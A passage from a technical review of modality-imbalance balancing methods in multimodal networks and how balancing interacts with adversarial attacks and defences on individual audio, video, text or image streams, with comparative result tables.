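Noise alone produced most of the accuracy gain on both datasets, although it does not single out the leading stream. The gain is therefore weak evidence that balancing worked. The fall in the ratio ρ during training on VGGSound is better evidence, though audio remained the leading stream.

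Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout measure this more directly, by the accuracy of a separate classifier on each encoder. On CREMA-D, the audio classifier was 31.6 points ahead of the video classifier after joint training, 23.3 points ahead with the scaling alone, and 10.4 points ahead with the noise as well. With the full method, the gap narrowed mostly because video accuracy rose from 26.6% to 44.2%, but also because audio accuracy fell from 58.2% to 54.6%.

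*On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) revised the factor to k = 1 − α tanh(ρ − 1). Under the original formula, the factor drops abruptly as soon as a stream pulls ahead. With α = 0.3, a stream only 1% ahead loses 29% of its gradient under the original formula and 0.3% under the revised one.

Leaving the leading stream alone and enlarging the other stream's gradient barely helped. Accuracy on CREMA-D rose from 66.9% to 67.2%, compared with 74.6% for slowing the leading stream. This is probably because the two streams share an error. If the leading stream still drives that error close to zero early in training, the other stream has little gradient left to enlarge.

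The baseline of 66.9% is higher than the 61.9% that OGM-GE had reached on the same dataset two years earlier. Ordinary training settings can matter as much as balancing. When Wei and colleagues reduced the batch size from 128 to 32 under plain joint training, accuracy rose by 5 points.

### Giving each stream its own loss

Wang and colleagues proposed Gradient-Blending to reduce overfitting. It gives each encoder its own classifier and loss, and training minimises a weighted sum of these losses and the fused loss.

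The extra losses give a modality its own error, separate from the shared one. In the two-class example, a video-only loss ignores the audio, so its error would be 0.378 instead of the shared 0.029.

Gradient-Blending sets its weights according to how much each stream overfits. Suppose that between two checkpoints the video network's loss falls by 0.5 on the training clips and by 0.4 on new clips. The gap between the two losses has grown by 0.1, and the loss on new clips has improved by 0.4, a ratio of 0.25. If the audio network's loss falls by 0.5 on the training clips but by only 0.1 on new ones, the ratio is 4. Gradient-Blending gives more weight to losses with a low ratio, so the video loss would count for more than the audio loss. Measuring the ratios requires training single-stream networks for a while first. In the tests of Wei and colleagues, this made training take 1.5 times as long,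 whereas gradient modulation added about 1%.

*PMR* (2022) gives the slow stream an extra loss based on class prototypes. A prototype is a typical set of features for a class, such as the average video features of all the clips of breaking glass. Each clip gets class probabilities according to how close its features are to each prototype, and the loss is lower when the right class gets a higher probability. If the video features of a breaking-glass clip are at distances of 1, 1.5 and 3 from the prototypes for breaking glass, scream and barking dog, a common formula (the exponential of minus the distance, scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1) gives breaking glass 57%. The extra loss can therefore keep training the video stream even when the fused network is already confident.

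PMR discourages very confident predictions from the dominant stream by adding an entropy term. *G2D* (2025) describes the term's purpose as reducing the dominant stream's influence on the others.

Both methods make the slow encoder produce more useful features. Neither one directly controls how much weight the fusion layer then gives those features.

### Changing the pace of learning

Wu and colleagues balance the conditional learning speeds of the two streams by taking additional training steps for whichever one falls behind. Their method reduced the utilization gap on hand gestures, removed it on 3D objects, and improved accuracy on all three of their datasets.

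MILES, a method by Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, calculates both streams' utilization rates on validation data after each epoch (one pass through the training data). If the utilization rates differ by more than a set threshold, MILES reduces the learning rate of the stream with the higher one for the next epoch. Otherwise, or if both utilization rates are negative, both streams train at the normal learning rate.

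The earlier network, with 80% accuracy from both streams, 75% from A alone and 30% from B alone, had rates of 0.625 for A and 0.0625 for B. A threshold of 0.2 and a reduction factor of 0.5 would halve A's learning rate for the next epoch. If the imbalance persists, A's learning rate stays at half its normal value and isn't halved again.

MILES also adds single-stream losses, which may account for much of its improvement. On LUMA, a dataset of images paired with spoken labels, the image classifier reached 29.8% after joint training and 75.1% with MILES. It reached 57.7% with the same losses but no change to the learning rate, so more than half of the improvement came without that change.

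Scaling the learning rate has a practical advantage over scaling the gradient. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which largely cancels any constant scaling. When Vo and colleagues multiplied the audio encoder's gradient by 1.48 on average on CMU-MOSI, the encoder's updates grew by a factor of only 1.17. This cancellation may also explain why gradient scaling without noise left the gap on LUMA almost unchanged when Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout tested it with Adam. Adam applies the learning rate after dividing the gradient, so the learning-rate reductions in MILES take full effect.

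### Comparisons between methods

In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, nearly all of the 17 balancing methods were more accurate than joint training. The table shows some of these methods. MMPareto combines the gradients of the fused and single-stream losses so that each update helps both.

| Training | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | VGGSound | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single stream | 59.4% | 55.1% | 41.3% | 80.6% |
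| Joint training | 65.5% | 65.6% | 48.1% | 79.0% |
| Gradient modulation | 67.8% | 67.0% | 48.3% | 80.5% |
| PMR | 67.2% | 67.1% | 50.4% | 79.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | 66.5% | 66.8% | 48.7% | not reported |
| Gradient-Blending | 71.6% | 68.8% | 51.4% | 79.6% |
| MMPareto | 80.0% | 74.6% | 49.4% | 81.2% |

The gains from balancing vary a lot between datasets, and no method is best on all of them. On CMU-MOSEI, where text is by far the best modality, joint training was less accurate than text alone. Only three of the 16 balancing methods that Xu and colleagues tested there did better than text alone, the best of them by 0.6 points.

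Results also depend heavily on who runs the experiment. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout and Vo and colleagues both measured how far the audio classifier was ahead of the video classifier on CREMA-D:

| Training | Lead of audio, Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout | Lead of audio, Vo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 31.6 points | 12.5 points |
| OGM-GE | 10.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Gradient-Blending | 2.2 points | 20.7 points |
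| MILES | −0.9 points | 40.2 points |

Gradient-Blending and MILES nearly removed the imbalance in Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout's experiments but made it worse in those of Vo and colleagues. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout tried 80 random combinations of settings for every method on each dataset. Vo and colleagues moved the methods into their own training set-up but kept the published settings, which they acknowledge probably hurt MILES. The two groups also used different training algorithms and numbers of video frames. A developer who applies a balancing method without tuning it should therefore measure reliance afterwards instead of assuming it has become more even.

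### Recent methods

Several newer methods refine the choice of which gradients to change. BalGrad, which Kwon and colleagues designed for vision-language models, reweights gradients according to each stream's contribution. It also removes conflicts between the gradients of different training objectives.

M-SAM (2025) combines Shapley values with sharpness-aware training, in which each update uses the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. This favours solutions that still work after small changes to the weights, not to the input. Vo and colleagues object that M-SAM, like OGM-GE, evaluates each stream using signals from the jointly trained network, which the dominant stream has already distorted.

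Probe-guided balancing (2026) attaches a small linear classifier, or probe, to each encoder. The probes are trained on the encoders' features but send no gradient back, so they don't affect the features they measure. Every 20 training steps, half of a batch is used to train the probes and the other half to test them. The method then enlarges the gradient of the encoder with the less accurate probe, by up to a factor of 1 + α. With α = 0.75, the video gradient in the OGM-GE example would grow by a factor of up to 1.75. Combining the two methods would reduce the ratio of the audio step to the video step from about nine to about five.

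Vo and colleagues argue that the boost fades as the streams become balanced. With two streams, however, their formula gives the weaker one a boost of:

1 + α × gap / (gap + ε)

The gap is the difference between the probes' accuracies, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weaker stream gets almost the full boost unless the gap is about as small as ε, so a lead of one percentage point has nearly the same effect as a lead of thirty.

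The table shows mean accuracy over five runs, in percent. The encoders for AVE and Kinetics-Sounds, two audio-visual datasets, started from pretrained weights.

| Dataset | Joint training | OGM-GE | Probe-guided | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 61.59 | 69.14 | 62.72 | 71.45 |
| CH-SIMS | 70.42 | 72.47 | 69.80 | 72.43 |
| CMU-MOSI | 72.42 | 72.68 | 71.89 | 72.60 |
| AVE | 86.54 | 86.96 | 87.41 | 87.23 |
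| Kinetics-Sounds | 79.05 | 77.25 | 79.17 | 77.33 |
| Sarcasm | 82.40 | 81.81 | 82.44 | 81.76 |

Combining the boost with OGM-GE worked best on CREMA-D, which had the largest imbalance. With 15 runs instead of five, the boost's contribution on top of OGM-GE shrank from 2.3 points to 1.6 but was still statistically significant. The boost alone added only 1.1 points to joint training, so even with cleaner measurements, boosting the slow stream was not a substitute for slowing the fast one. In the two-class example, undoing the effect of the shared error would take a factor of about thirteen, but the method never uses a factor above two.

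Combining the methods gave accuracy 1.72 points lower than joint training on Kinetics-Sounds and 0.64 points lower on the image-text dataset Sarcasm. Accuracy was also 1.64 points lower on Food-101 with frozen encoders and 4.56 points lower on AVE with encoders trained from random weights. OGM-GE seems to be responsible, because accuracy with the boost alone was close to that of joint training or slightly above it. Vo and colleagues suggest that AVE had too little data for either encoder to learn well from scratch, so slowing either one did harm.

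Pretraining made the combination safer on AVE, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit. The encoders for Kinetics-Sounds were pretrained too, and OGM-GE still lowered accuracy. When Wei and colleagues trained on that dataset from scratch, their version of gradient modulation raised accuracy by 2.4 points. In both cases where accuracy fell, joint training had left little imbalance to correct. The probes' accuracies differed by less than 4 points on both datasets, compared with about 27 on CREMA-D.

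### When an uneven split is right

Suppose that sound identifies the correct one of two classes 90% of the time and the picture does so 60% of the time, with independent errors and no sign of which clips are difficult. The best policy is to rely completely on sound, even when the picture disagrees, which gives 90% accuracy. A network that weighted the two equally would be right on the 54% of clips where both were right and would guess correctly on half of the 42% where they disagreed, for a total of 75%.

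The picture becomes useful if its quality varies and the network can detect which clips are clear. The network could then rely on the picture for those clips and on the sound for the rest. This requires a well-trained video encoder, even if the network still relies on sound for most clips.

Joint training often leaves a much larger imbalance between the streams than their difference in information justifies. The experiments of Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout allow a rough check of this. The table compares the stronger classifier's lead in a fused network with the stronger stream's lead when each stream is trained in a separate network. Figures are percentage points of accuracy, or of F1 score for the film dataset MM-IMDb.

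| Dataset | Joint training | MILES | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 31.6 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| Written and spoken digits | 44.6 | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| LUMA | 41.2 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| MM-IMDb | 34.6 | 27.6 | 25.5 |

On all four datasets, MILES brought one modality's lead over the other close to that of the separate networks and was more accurate than joint training. This suggests that balancing methods should aim to train each encoder about as well as it could be trained alone, rather than try to make them equal. The fusion layer might still use the two sets of features unevenly.

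Balancing the modalities too strongly can reduce accuracy. On LUMA, Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout varied how sharply MILES cut the dominant stream's learning rate. Joint training had reached a fused accuracy of 98.2%. Halving the learning rate raised this to 99.7%, with the audio classifier at 95.1% and the image classifier at 75.1%. Cutting the rate to a hundredth reduced the difference between the classifiers to about 5 points, but mostly by damaging the audio encoder, and fused accuracy fell to 86.7%.

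Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with Shapley values, which measure how much the fused network uses each modality. As they adjusted a method's settings to reduce imbalance, accuracy first rose and then fell, and the most balanced network could be less accurate than one with no balancing. On CREMA-D, they show results for Gradient-Blending and AGM, which scales gradients by each stream's Shapley contribution. It is unclear how often the decline occurs with other methods or datasets. Huang and Wei list how to find the best level of balance in practice as an open question.

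Vo and colleagues compared OGM-GE on CREMA-D with InfoReg, which restrains the dominant stream according to how quickly it acquires information. Both encoders had higher probe accuracy when trained with InfoReg, and the gap between them was smaller, at 2.9 points against 6.4 with OGM-GE. Yet the OGM-GE network was more accurate overall, at 69.1% against 67.7%.

Sentiment data may have little imbalance that training can correct. Probe-guided balancing left the gap between the best and worst streams on CMU-MOSI almost unchanged, at 22.5 points compared with 22.1 after joint training. Increasing the boost sixfold had no clear effect on accuracy. Vo and colleagues think that sound and facial expressions carry less information about sentiment there than words do, though Adam probably contributed to the result by cancelling the boost. They also warn that their method cannot detect a useless stream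 and would amplify the gradients of one containing only noise.

A developer may accept some loss of accuracy in return for a network that can still work when one modality fails. On MM-IMDb, MILES raised the poster classifier's score from 27.9 to 36.6, while a network trained only on posters reached 38.9. Above 38.9, the main way left to balance the two modalities would be to make the network worse at classifying films from plot summaries.

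## Whether balancing changes which stream to attack

Researchers seldom attack the networks they have balanced. Yang and colleagues did, using Kinetics-Sounds, a set of ten-second clips of 31 human actions. They trained late-fusion networks in several ways, attacked the sound and the picture separately, and removed each one. They thus measured both how much each network relied on a stream and how easily an attack on that stream could mislead it.

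### Attacks on one stream at a time

Each network had two ResNet-18 encoders, one for the sound and one for three frames of the video. PGD altered one stream at a time with an l2 budget of 1.0. The table gives the share of clips that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Clean | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Audio missing | Video missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.643 | 0.110 | 0.616 | 0.230 | 0.480 |
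| OGM-GE | 0.651 | 0.116 | 0.624 | 0.207 | 0.463 |
| PMR | 0.689 | 0.152 | 0.649 | 0.315 | 0.484 |
| Gradient-Blending | 0.704 | 0.157 | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.483 |

Audio was by far the better target in every network. Attacking it lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points more than attacking the video did, and no balancing method changed this difference by more than a point.

This is weak evidence for OGM-GE, because the method barely changed the network's reliance. The jointly trained network lost 41.3 points without audio and 16.3 without video, while the OGM-GE network lost 44.4 and 18.8. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* argues that a network's bias towards one stream sets in early and that later gradient modulation cannot reverse it, which may explain the small change. Its experiments used sentiment data, so the explanation may not apply here.

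Gradient-Blending is a better test because it did even out reliance. The network trained with it lost 27.4 points without audio and 22.1 without video, yet it lost 54.7 points when audio was attacked and only 4.8 when video was attacked. A developer who ran only the missing-stream test would have concluded that the network was nearly balanced.

Balancing did have smaller effects. After an audio attack, the model kept 22% of its clean accuracy with Gradient-Blending, compared with 17% with joint training. Attacks on video became slightly more harmful, lowering accuracy by 4.8 points instead of 2.7. Both changes fit the robustness bound if balancing enlarged the video margin and gave video more weight.

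Adversarial training roughly halved the gap in vulnerability between the two streams but hardly changed the network's reliance on them, whereas Gradient-Blending had made reliance more even without closing the gap. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on attacked clips, its accuracy with the audio attacked rose to 0.369, and the difference between the two attacks fell to 26.3 points. Its accuracy was 0.262 without audio and 0.482 without video, so it still relied more on audio. At least on this dataset, reliance and vulnerability can change separately.

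### Attacks on both streams at once

Yang and colleagues also attacked both streams at once, with a budget of 0.5, on three datasets. One of these, UCF101, contains clips of 101 actions, and its two streams are colour frames and optical flow.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Kinetics-Sounds, attacked | UCF101, clean | UCF101, attacked | VGGSound, clean | VGGSound, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
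| Joint training | 0.643 | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.496 | 0.056 |
| OGM-GE | 0.651 | 0.270 | 0.743 | 0.377 | 0.498 | 0.069 |
| PMR | 0.689 | 0.331 | 0.742 | 0.292 | 0.503 | 0.059 |
| Gradient-Blending | 0.704 | 0.344 | 0.784 | 0.205 | 0.529 | 0.174 |
| Adversarial training | 0.656 | 0.507 | 0.728 | 0.598 | 0.509 | 0.409 |

Balancing made the network harder to attack on Kinetics-Sounds and, with Gradient-Blending, on VGGSound. On UCF101, all three balancing methods made it easier to attack. Gradient-Blending raised clean accuracy there by 4.2 points but more than halved accuracy under attack. The four networks ranked in the same order on UCF101 under the single-step attack, FGM, with accuracies from 0.506 for joint training down to 0.432 for Gradient-Blending.

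According to the bound, balancing could have weakened the UCF101 networks by reducing the fused margin, moving weight onto the more sensitive stream, or making the encoders more sensitive. Gradient-Blending's higher clean accuracy makes a general fall in margins less likely, though accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive, not on its size. A change in fusion weights alone could have been enough to weaken the networks, as the earlier reweighting example showed.

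The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, because Yang and colleagues did not attack or remove single streams in the balanced UCF101 networks. Measuring the margins, fusion weights and input gradients of the jointly trained and Gradient-Blending networks on the same clips would help tell the explanations apart.

Balancing can also reduce sensitivity. Zhang and Zhang estimated how far the inputs to a Kinetics-Sounds network could all move, by an equal l2 distance in each stream, before the prediction might change. GMML, a recent form of gradient modulation, raised this distance from 0.073 to 0.126. Nearly all of the improvement came from a 1.32-fold increase in the average margin and a 1.29-fold decrease in the encoders' combined sensitivity.

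Audio remained the more sensitive stream, with an estimated sensitivity 1.39 times that of video after joint training and 1.26 times after GMML. Zhang and Zhang's own method, SAGG, leaves out training clips in which either stream looks corrupted and reduced the ratio to 1.13. With equal fusion weights, audio would still have the weaker guarantee in all three networks.

### Training a network to raise the bound

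Yang and colleagues designed Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) to improve the bound directly. In an ordinary late-fusion network, the same weights determine both how well a stream separates two classes and how much that stream counts in the fused score, so it is hard to adjust one without changing the other.

CRMT separates them. Each stream gets a classifier whose rows, one per class, all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The classifier can therefore no longer increase a stream's influence by growing its weights. A separate set of numbers, a, now controls that influence. If sₖ,₁ and sₖ,₂ are the two streams' own scores for class k, the fused score is:

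hₖ = aₖ,₁sₖ,₁ + aₖ,₂sₖ,₂ + bₖ

Training then has two steps. The first adds a term to the usual loss that enlarges whichever margin is smaller. For a clip of class y, the term is:

L₁ = log Σₘ [Σ_{k≠y} exp(sₖ,ₘ) / exp(s_y,ₘ)]

With a single rival class, each stream adds exp(−margin) to the sum. If the audio margin is 3 and the video margin is 0.5, audio adds 0.050 and video adds 0.607, so 92% of the push towards larger margins goes to video. An ordinary joint loss would push both margins equally, with a strength of only 0.029. With two classes, the pushes from L₁ always add up to 1, so they do not fade as the network becomes confident.

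L₁ has no term for sensitivity, so an encoder could reduce it just by enlarging its features, which would leave the stream no safer.

The second step does take sensitivity into account. It freezes the encoders and classifiers and adjusts only the numbers a to raise the average lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs.

Raising the bound can make reliance more uneven. In the earlier worked example, stream 1 was dominant but stream 2 had the weaker guarantee. The bound for an attack on both streams is highest when each stream's fusion weight is proportional to its margin divided by the square of its sensitivity, which makes stream 1's weight 108 times stream 2's. These weights raise that bound from 1.11 to 3.00, but the network now relies almost entirely on stream 1. Stream 1 also becomes the better target, with a bound of 3.0 against 54 for stream 2.

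On Kinetics-Sounds, audio was the dominant modality and the more sensitive one, so moving weight away from it should improve the bound and even out reliance.

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of CRMT separately on UCF101. The orthogonal classifiers did not help on their own, but each training step did, especially against larger attacks. The second step alone did little to even out the streams' vulnerability indicators. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poorly trained features, which reweighting cannot repair.

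### Similar reliance with unequal vulnerability

CRMT made the Kinetics-Sounds network more accurate, more robust and slightly more dependent on video than on audio:

| Training | Clean | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Audio missing | Video missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.643 | 0.110 | 0.616 | 0.230 | 0.480 |
| CRMT | 0.758 | 0.327 | 0.682 | 0.591 | 0.560 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 0.762 | 0.464 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.547 |

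The CRMT network lost 16.7 points without audio and 19.8 without video. It lost 43.1 points when audio was attacked and 7.6 when video was attacked. An attacker who ran the missing-stream test and followed the rule "attack the stream it relies on" would therefore have chosen video, the wrong target. But the two losses in that test differ by only about three points, so the rule is better described as unhelpful here than as strongly misleading.

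The difference between the two attacks shrank from 50.6 points with joint training to 35.5 with CRMT. Less reliance on audio may have contributed, but CRMT also enlarges margins and adjusts the fusion weights for sensitivity, so the results don't isolate the effect of reliance. Gradient-Blending, which came close to equal reliance without adjusting for sensitivity, left the difference at 49.9. Adding adversarial training to CRMT reduced the difference to 23.4, but audio was still the better target.

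CRMT worked less well on other datasets. On UCF101 it raised clean accuracy by 4.7 points, but accuracy with both streams attacked was only 0.433, compared with 0.431 for joint training. Yang and colleagues also applied CRMT's first step to a transformer for VGGSound. Accuracy rose from 0.228 to 0.237 with the audio attacked and fell from 0.431 to 0.428 with the video attacked. Audio was therefore the better target on VGGSound too, though Yang and colleagues did not test the other balancing methods there.

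Yang and colleagues' test on Food-101, a set of food pictures with text, gives a more extreme case of unequal reliance. A jointly trained network was right 82.2% of the time with both streams, 78.3% without the picture and 5.0% without the text. Attacking the picture lowered the network's accuracy to 72.8%, so a small, well-chosen change to the picture did more than twice as much damage as removing it. They did not attack the text, which may well have been an even better target. Kwon and colleagues, however, had found that images mattered more on the same dataset.

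### Penalising sensitivity during training

The balancing methods have no term for how steeply the output changes with the input. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add one in a method called VARMAT. It extends fast adversarial training by adding a penalty to the loss:

β × (‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖ + …)

Here gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoded features of stream m, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the remaining error, a stream's fusion weight or the slope of its margin. The potential reduction is greatest in the stream whose gradient has the largest norm.

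The table adds VARMAT to the earlier results for HighMMT on CMU-MOSEI, again in percent and for PGD attacks of strength 0.5.

| Adversarial training | Equal split, no penalty | Equal split, VARMAT | Shifted budget, no penalty | Shifted budget, VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76 | 68.49 | 55.12 | 64.91 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77 | 68.58 | 58.86 | 65.00 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79 | 67.46 | 58.65 | 64.20 |
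| FGSM-PCO | 61.73 | 65.58 | 53.63 | 58.15 |

The penalty improved robustness in every case and changed clean accuracy by about a point at most. In attacks on one stream at a time, the most vulnerable streams gained the most. Aiming the attack still made it more effective. Shifting the budget lowered the FGSM-RS network's accuracy by an additional 0.6 points without the penalty and 3.6 points with it, so the advantage of aiming grew even though the network became much more robust overall. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not run missing-stream tests, so it is unclear whether the penalty also changed reliance.

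They compared VARMAT with simpler ways of using the same information, again under the equal-split attack:

| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| Training attacks on video only | 51.88 | 59.96 | 62.76 | 64.98 |
| Training attacks with a shifted budget | 35.54 | 17.51 | 52.14 | 26.60 |
| Penalty on the most vulnerable stream only | 62.63 | 66.79 | 65.15 | 63.45 |
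| VARMAT, penalty on all streams | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |

Training only against attacks on video, the most vulnerable stream in the undefended network, made three of the four networks less robust to an attack on all streams. Penalising only the stream that was most vulnerable in each epoch made all four more robust, but less so than penalising every stream. Protecting only the currently most vulnerable stream therefore seems to leave the others too weak.

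Shifting the training budget from epoch to epoch did the most harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with fast training methods that reuse perturbations from earlier epochs. This may not be the whole explanation, because FGSM-RS also lost 20 points, and they describe it as the one method that does not use information from earlier epochs.

The attacks on these networks targeted their encoded features, and the protection did not always carry over to raw inputs. Under an attack of strength 0.1 on the inputs, the VARMAT networks based on FGSM-EP and FGSM-PCO stayed above 50%, but the one based on FGSM-RS fell to 9.58%. Some of the altered inputs may have fallen outside the range possible for a real recording. The test also has no figures for networks without the penalty, so it does not show whether VARMAT made the networks more resistant to attacks on raw inputs.

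The benefit also varied with the dataset. Under the equal-split attack, VARMAT raised the FGSM-PCO network's accuracy on UR-FUNNY from 41.21% to 59.55%, but no VARMAT network exceeded 11.1% on AVMNIST, which pairs written and spoken digits.

### Leaving out the attacked stream

The CRMT network classified 59.1% of the Kinetics-Sounds clips correctly without sound, but only 32.7% with attacked sound. For Gradient-Blending, the figures were 43.0% and 15.7%. Both networks would have been much more accurate if they had ignored the attacked sound, but neither had a way to detect it.

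*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* presents a network that can do this when it has at least three streams. The researchers keep the trained encoders fixed and add two parts:

1. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features from all the streams. It gives a probability that each stream is the altered one, and a probability that none is.
2. Several small fusion networks make their own combination of the features. Each leaves out a different stream, and one uses them all. The model averages their outputs according to the odd-one-out probabilities.

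If the odd-one-out network assigns a 90% probability to the sound having been altered, 90% of the fused result comes from the combination without sound. The researchers train both parts on clean examples and examples with one stream under attack. They test the defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

The researchers used first-person kitchen videos (EPIC-Kitchens), driving scenes (KITTI) and spoken film reviews (CMU-MOSI). The table gives accuracy for actions and for positive or negative sentiment, and average precision for cars, all in percent. The fifth column shows the score of a separate network trained without that stream.

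| Task | Stream attacked | Ordinary fusion | Robust fusion | Trained without the stream | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Picture | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 | 73.4 |
| Kitchen actions | Motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 88.6 |
| Kitchen actions | Sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 84.7 |
| Cars | Picture | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| Cars | LiDAR depth map | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 98.2 |
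| Cars | Stereo depth map | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Sentiment | Sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 95.3 |
| Sentiment | Video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 91.2 |
| Sentiment | Text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 86.4 |

With ordinary fusion, two clean streams could not compensate for an attacked one. On the kitchen videos, attacking any one of the three streams reduced accuracy from 30.2% to zero. Robust fusion recovered most of the accuracy a network could achieve without the attacked stream. It reduced clean accuracy little or not at all on the kitchen and sentiment tasks, and by three points for cars.

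The defence also changed the best target for an attacker who wants the detector to miss cars. Altering the LiDAR depth map did the most damage to the ordinary network, while altering the picture did the most damage to the defended one.

Once a network can leave out an attacked stream, the effect of an attack becomes more like the effect of losing that stream. For each defended network in the table, the most harmful attack was on the stream that the other two were least able to replace. The same was true for pedestrians on KITTI but not for cyclists. Reliance may therefore predict the best target better in defended networks than in undefended ones, although three tasks are few and the differences on KITTI are small.

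In all three tasks in the table, the odd-one-out network was also worst at detecting attacks on the stream that was hardest to replace. The researchers explain that inconsistencies are harder to detect when the streams share less information. Attacking that stream therefore does more damage and is less likely to be detected.

This defence would not work the same way for the two-stream networks on Kinetics-Sounds. If the sound suggests a guitar and the picture suggests a drum, the disagreement alone does not show which one has been altered. The experiments were also limited to attacks on one stream at a time.

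Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, offer a guarantee that covers attacks on all streams at once. Their model makes many predictions, each from a small random sample of the elements in each stream, such as audio frames or pixels, and takes the most common answer. If a recording has 400 audio frames, the model samples 20, and an attacker has altered 10, about 60% of the samples will contain no altered frame. If the same numbers applied to the video, about 35% would have nothing altered in either stream.

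The guarantee holds only when the attacker changes a limited number of elements, however large each change is, so it does not cover a tiny change to every pixel. For a given set of votes, each stream's protection depends on the fraction of it that the model samples, and the formula has no term for how much the model relies on that stream. Reliance could still affect protection in practice, because a developer may need to sample more of a dominant stream to keep the model accurate, and that would weaken the stream's guarantee.

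### Limits of the comparison

The single-stream comparison of balancing methods comes from one group and one dataset. Yang and colleagues give one figure per method without the variation between runs, so a difference as small as 0.110 versus 0.116 could be chance. The encoders were also small, and different ones could have changed the imbalance the methods started from. When the group replaced the audio encoder with a transformer, the jointly trained network was only 6.8 points less accurate without audio than without video, instead of 25.0.

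Giving both streams the same l2 budget may matter more. If each of the three video frames has 224 × 224 pixels and the spectrogram has the size described earlier, allowing the same average change per value would make the video budget 4.2 times the audio budget. Video attacks would then do more damage than they do under equal budgets, and nobody has shown that audio would still be the better target.

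This problem matters less for the finding that balancing left the difference unchanged, because every network was attacked with the same budgets. But if fairer budgets made the two attacks about equally harmful, even a small effect of balancing could change which stream is the better target. This is possible, since Gradient-Blending made video attacks slightly more harmful.

Few balancing papers from 2025 and 2026 test attacks. *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Functional Progress* (2026) compares methods on six datasets by accuracy and related measures on ordinary inputs. Vo and colleagues judge their probe-guided method by accuracy and, for medical scans, by how well the network outlines tumours. Gong and colleagues derive a bound on the smallest harmful perturbation but test their networks with random noise and blanked text. They leave generalisation under adversarial conditions to future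 work. Zhang and Zhang also test with random noise and missing streams.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack when testing robustness. When Yang and colleagues added it to both streams of the Kinetics-Sounds networks, accuracy was 0.525 with joint training, 0.480 with PMR and 0.462 with Gradient-Blending. Under PGD the order reversed, and Gradient-Blending did best.
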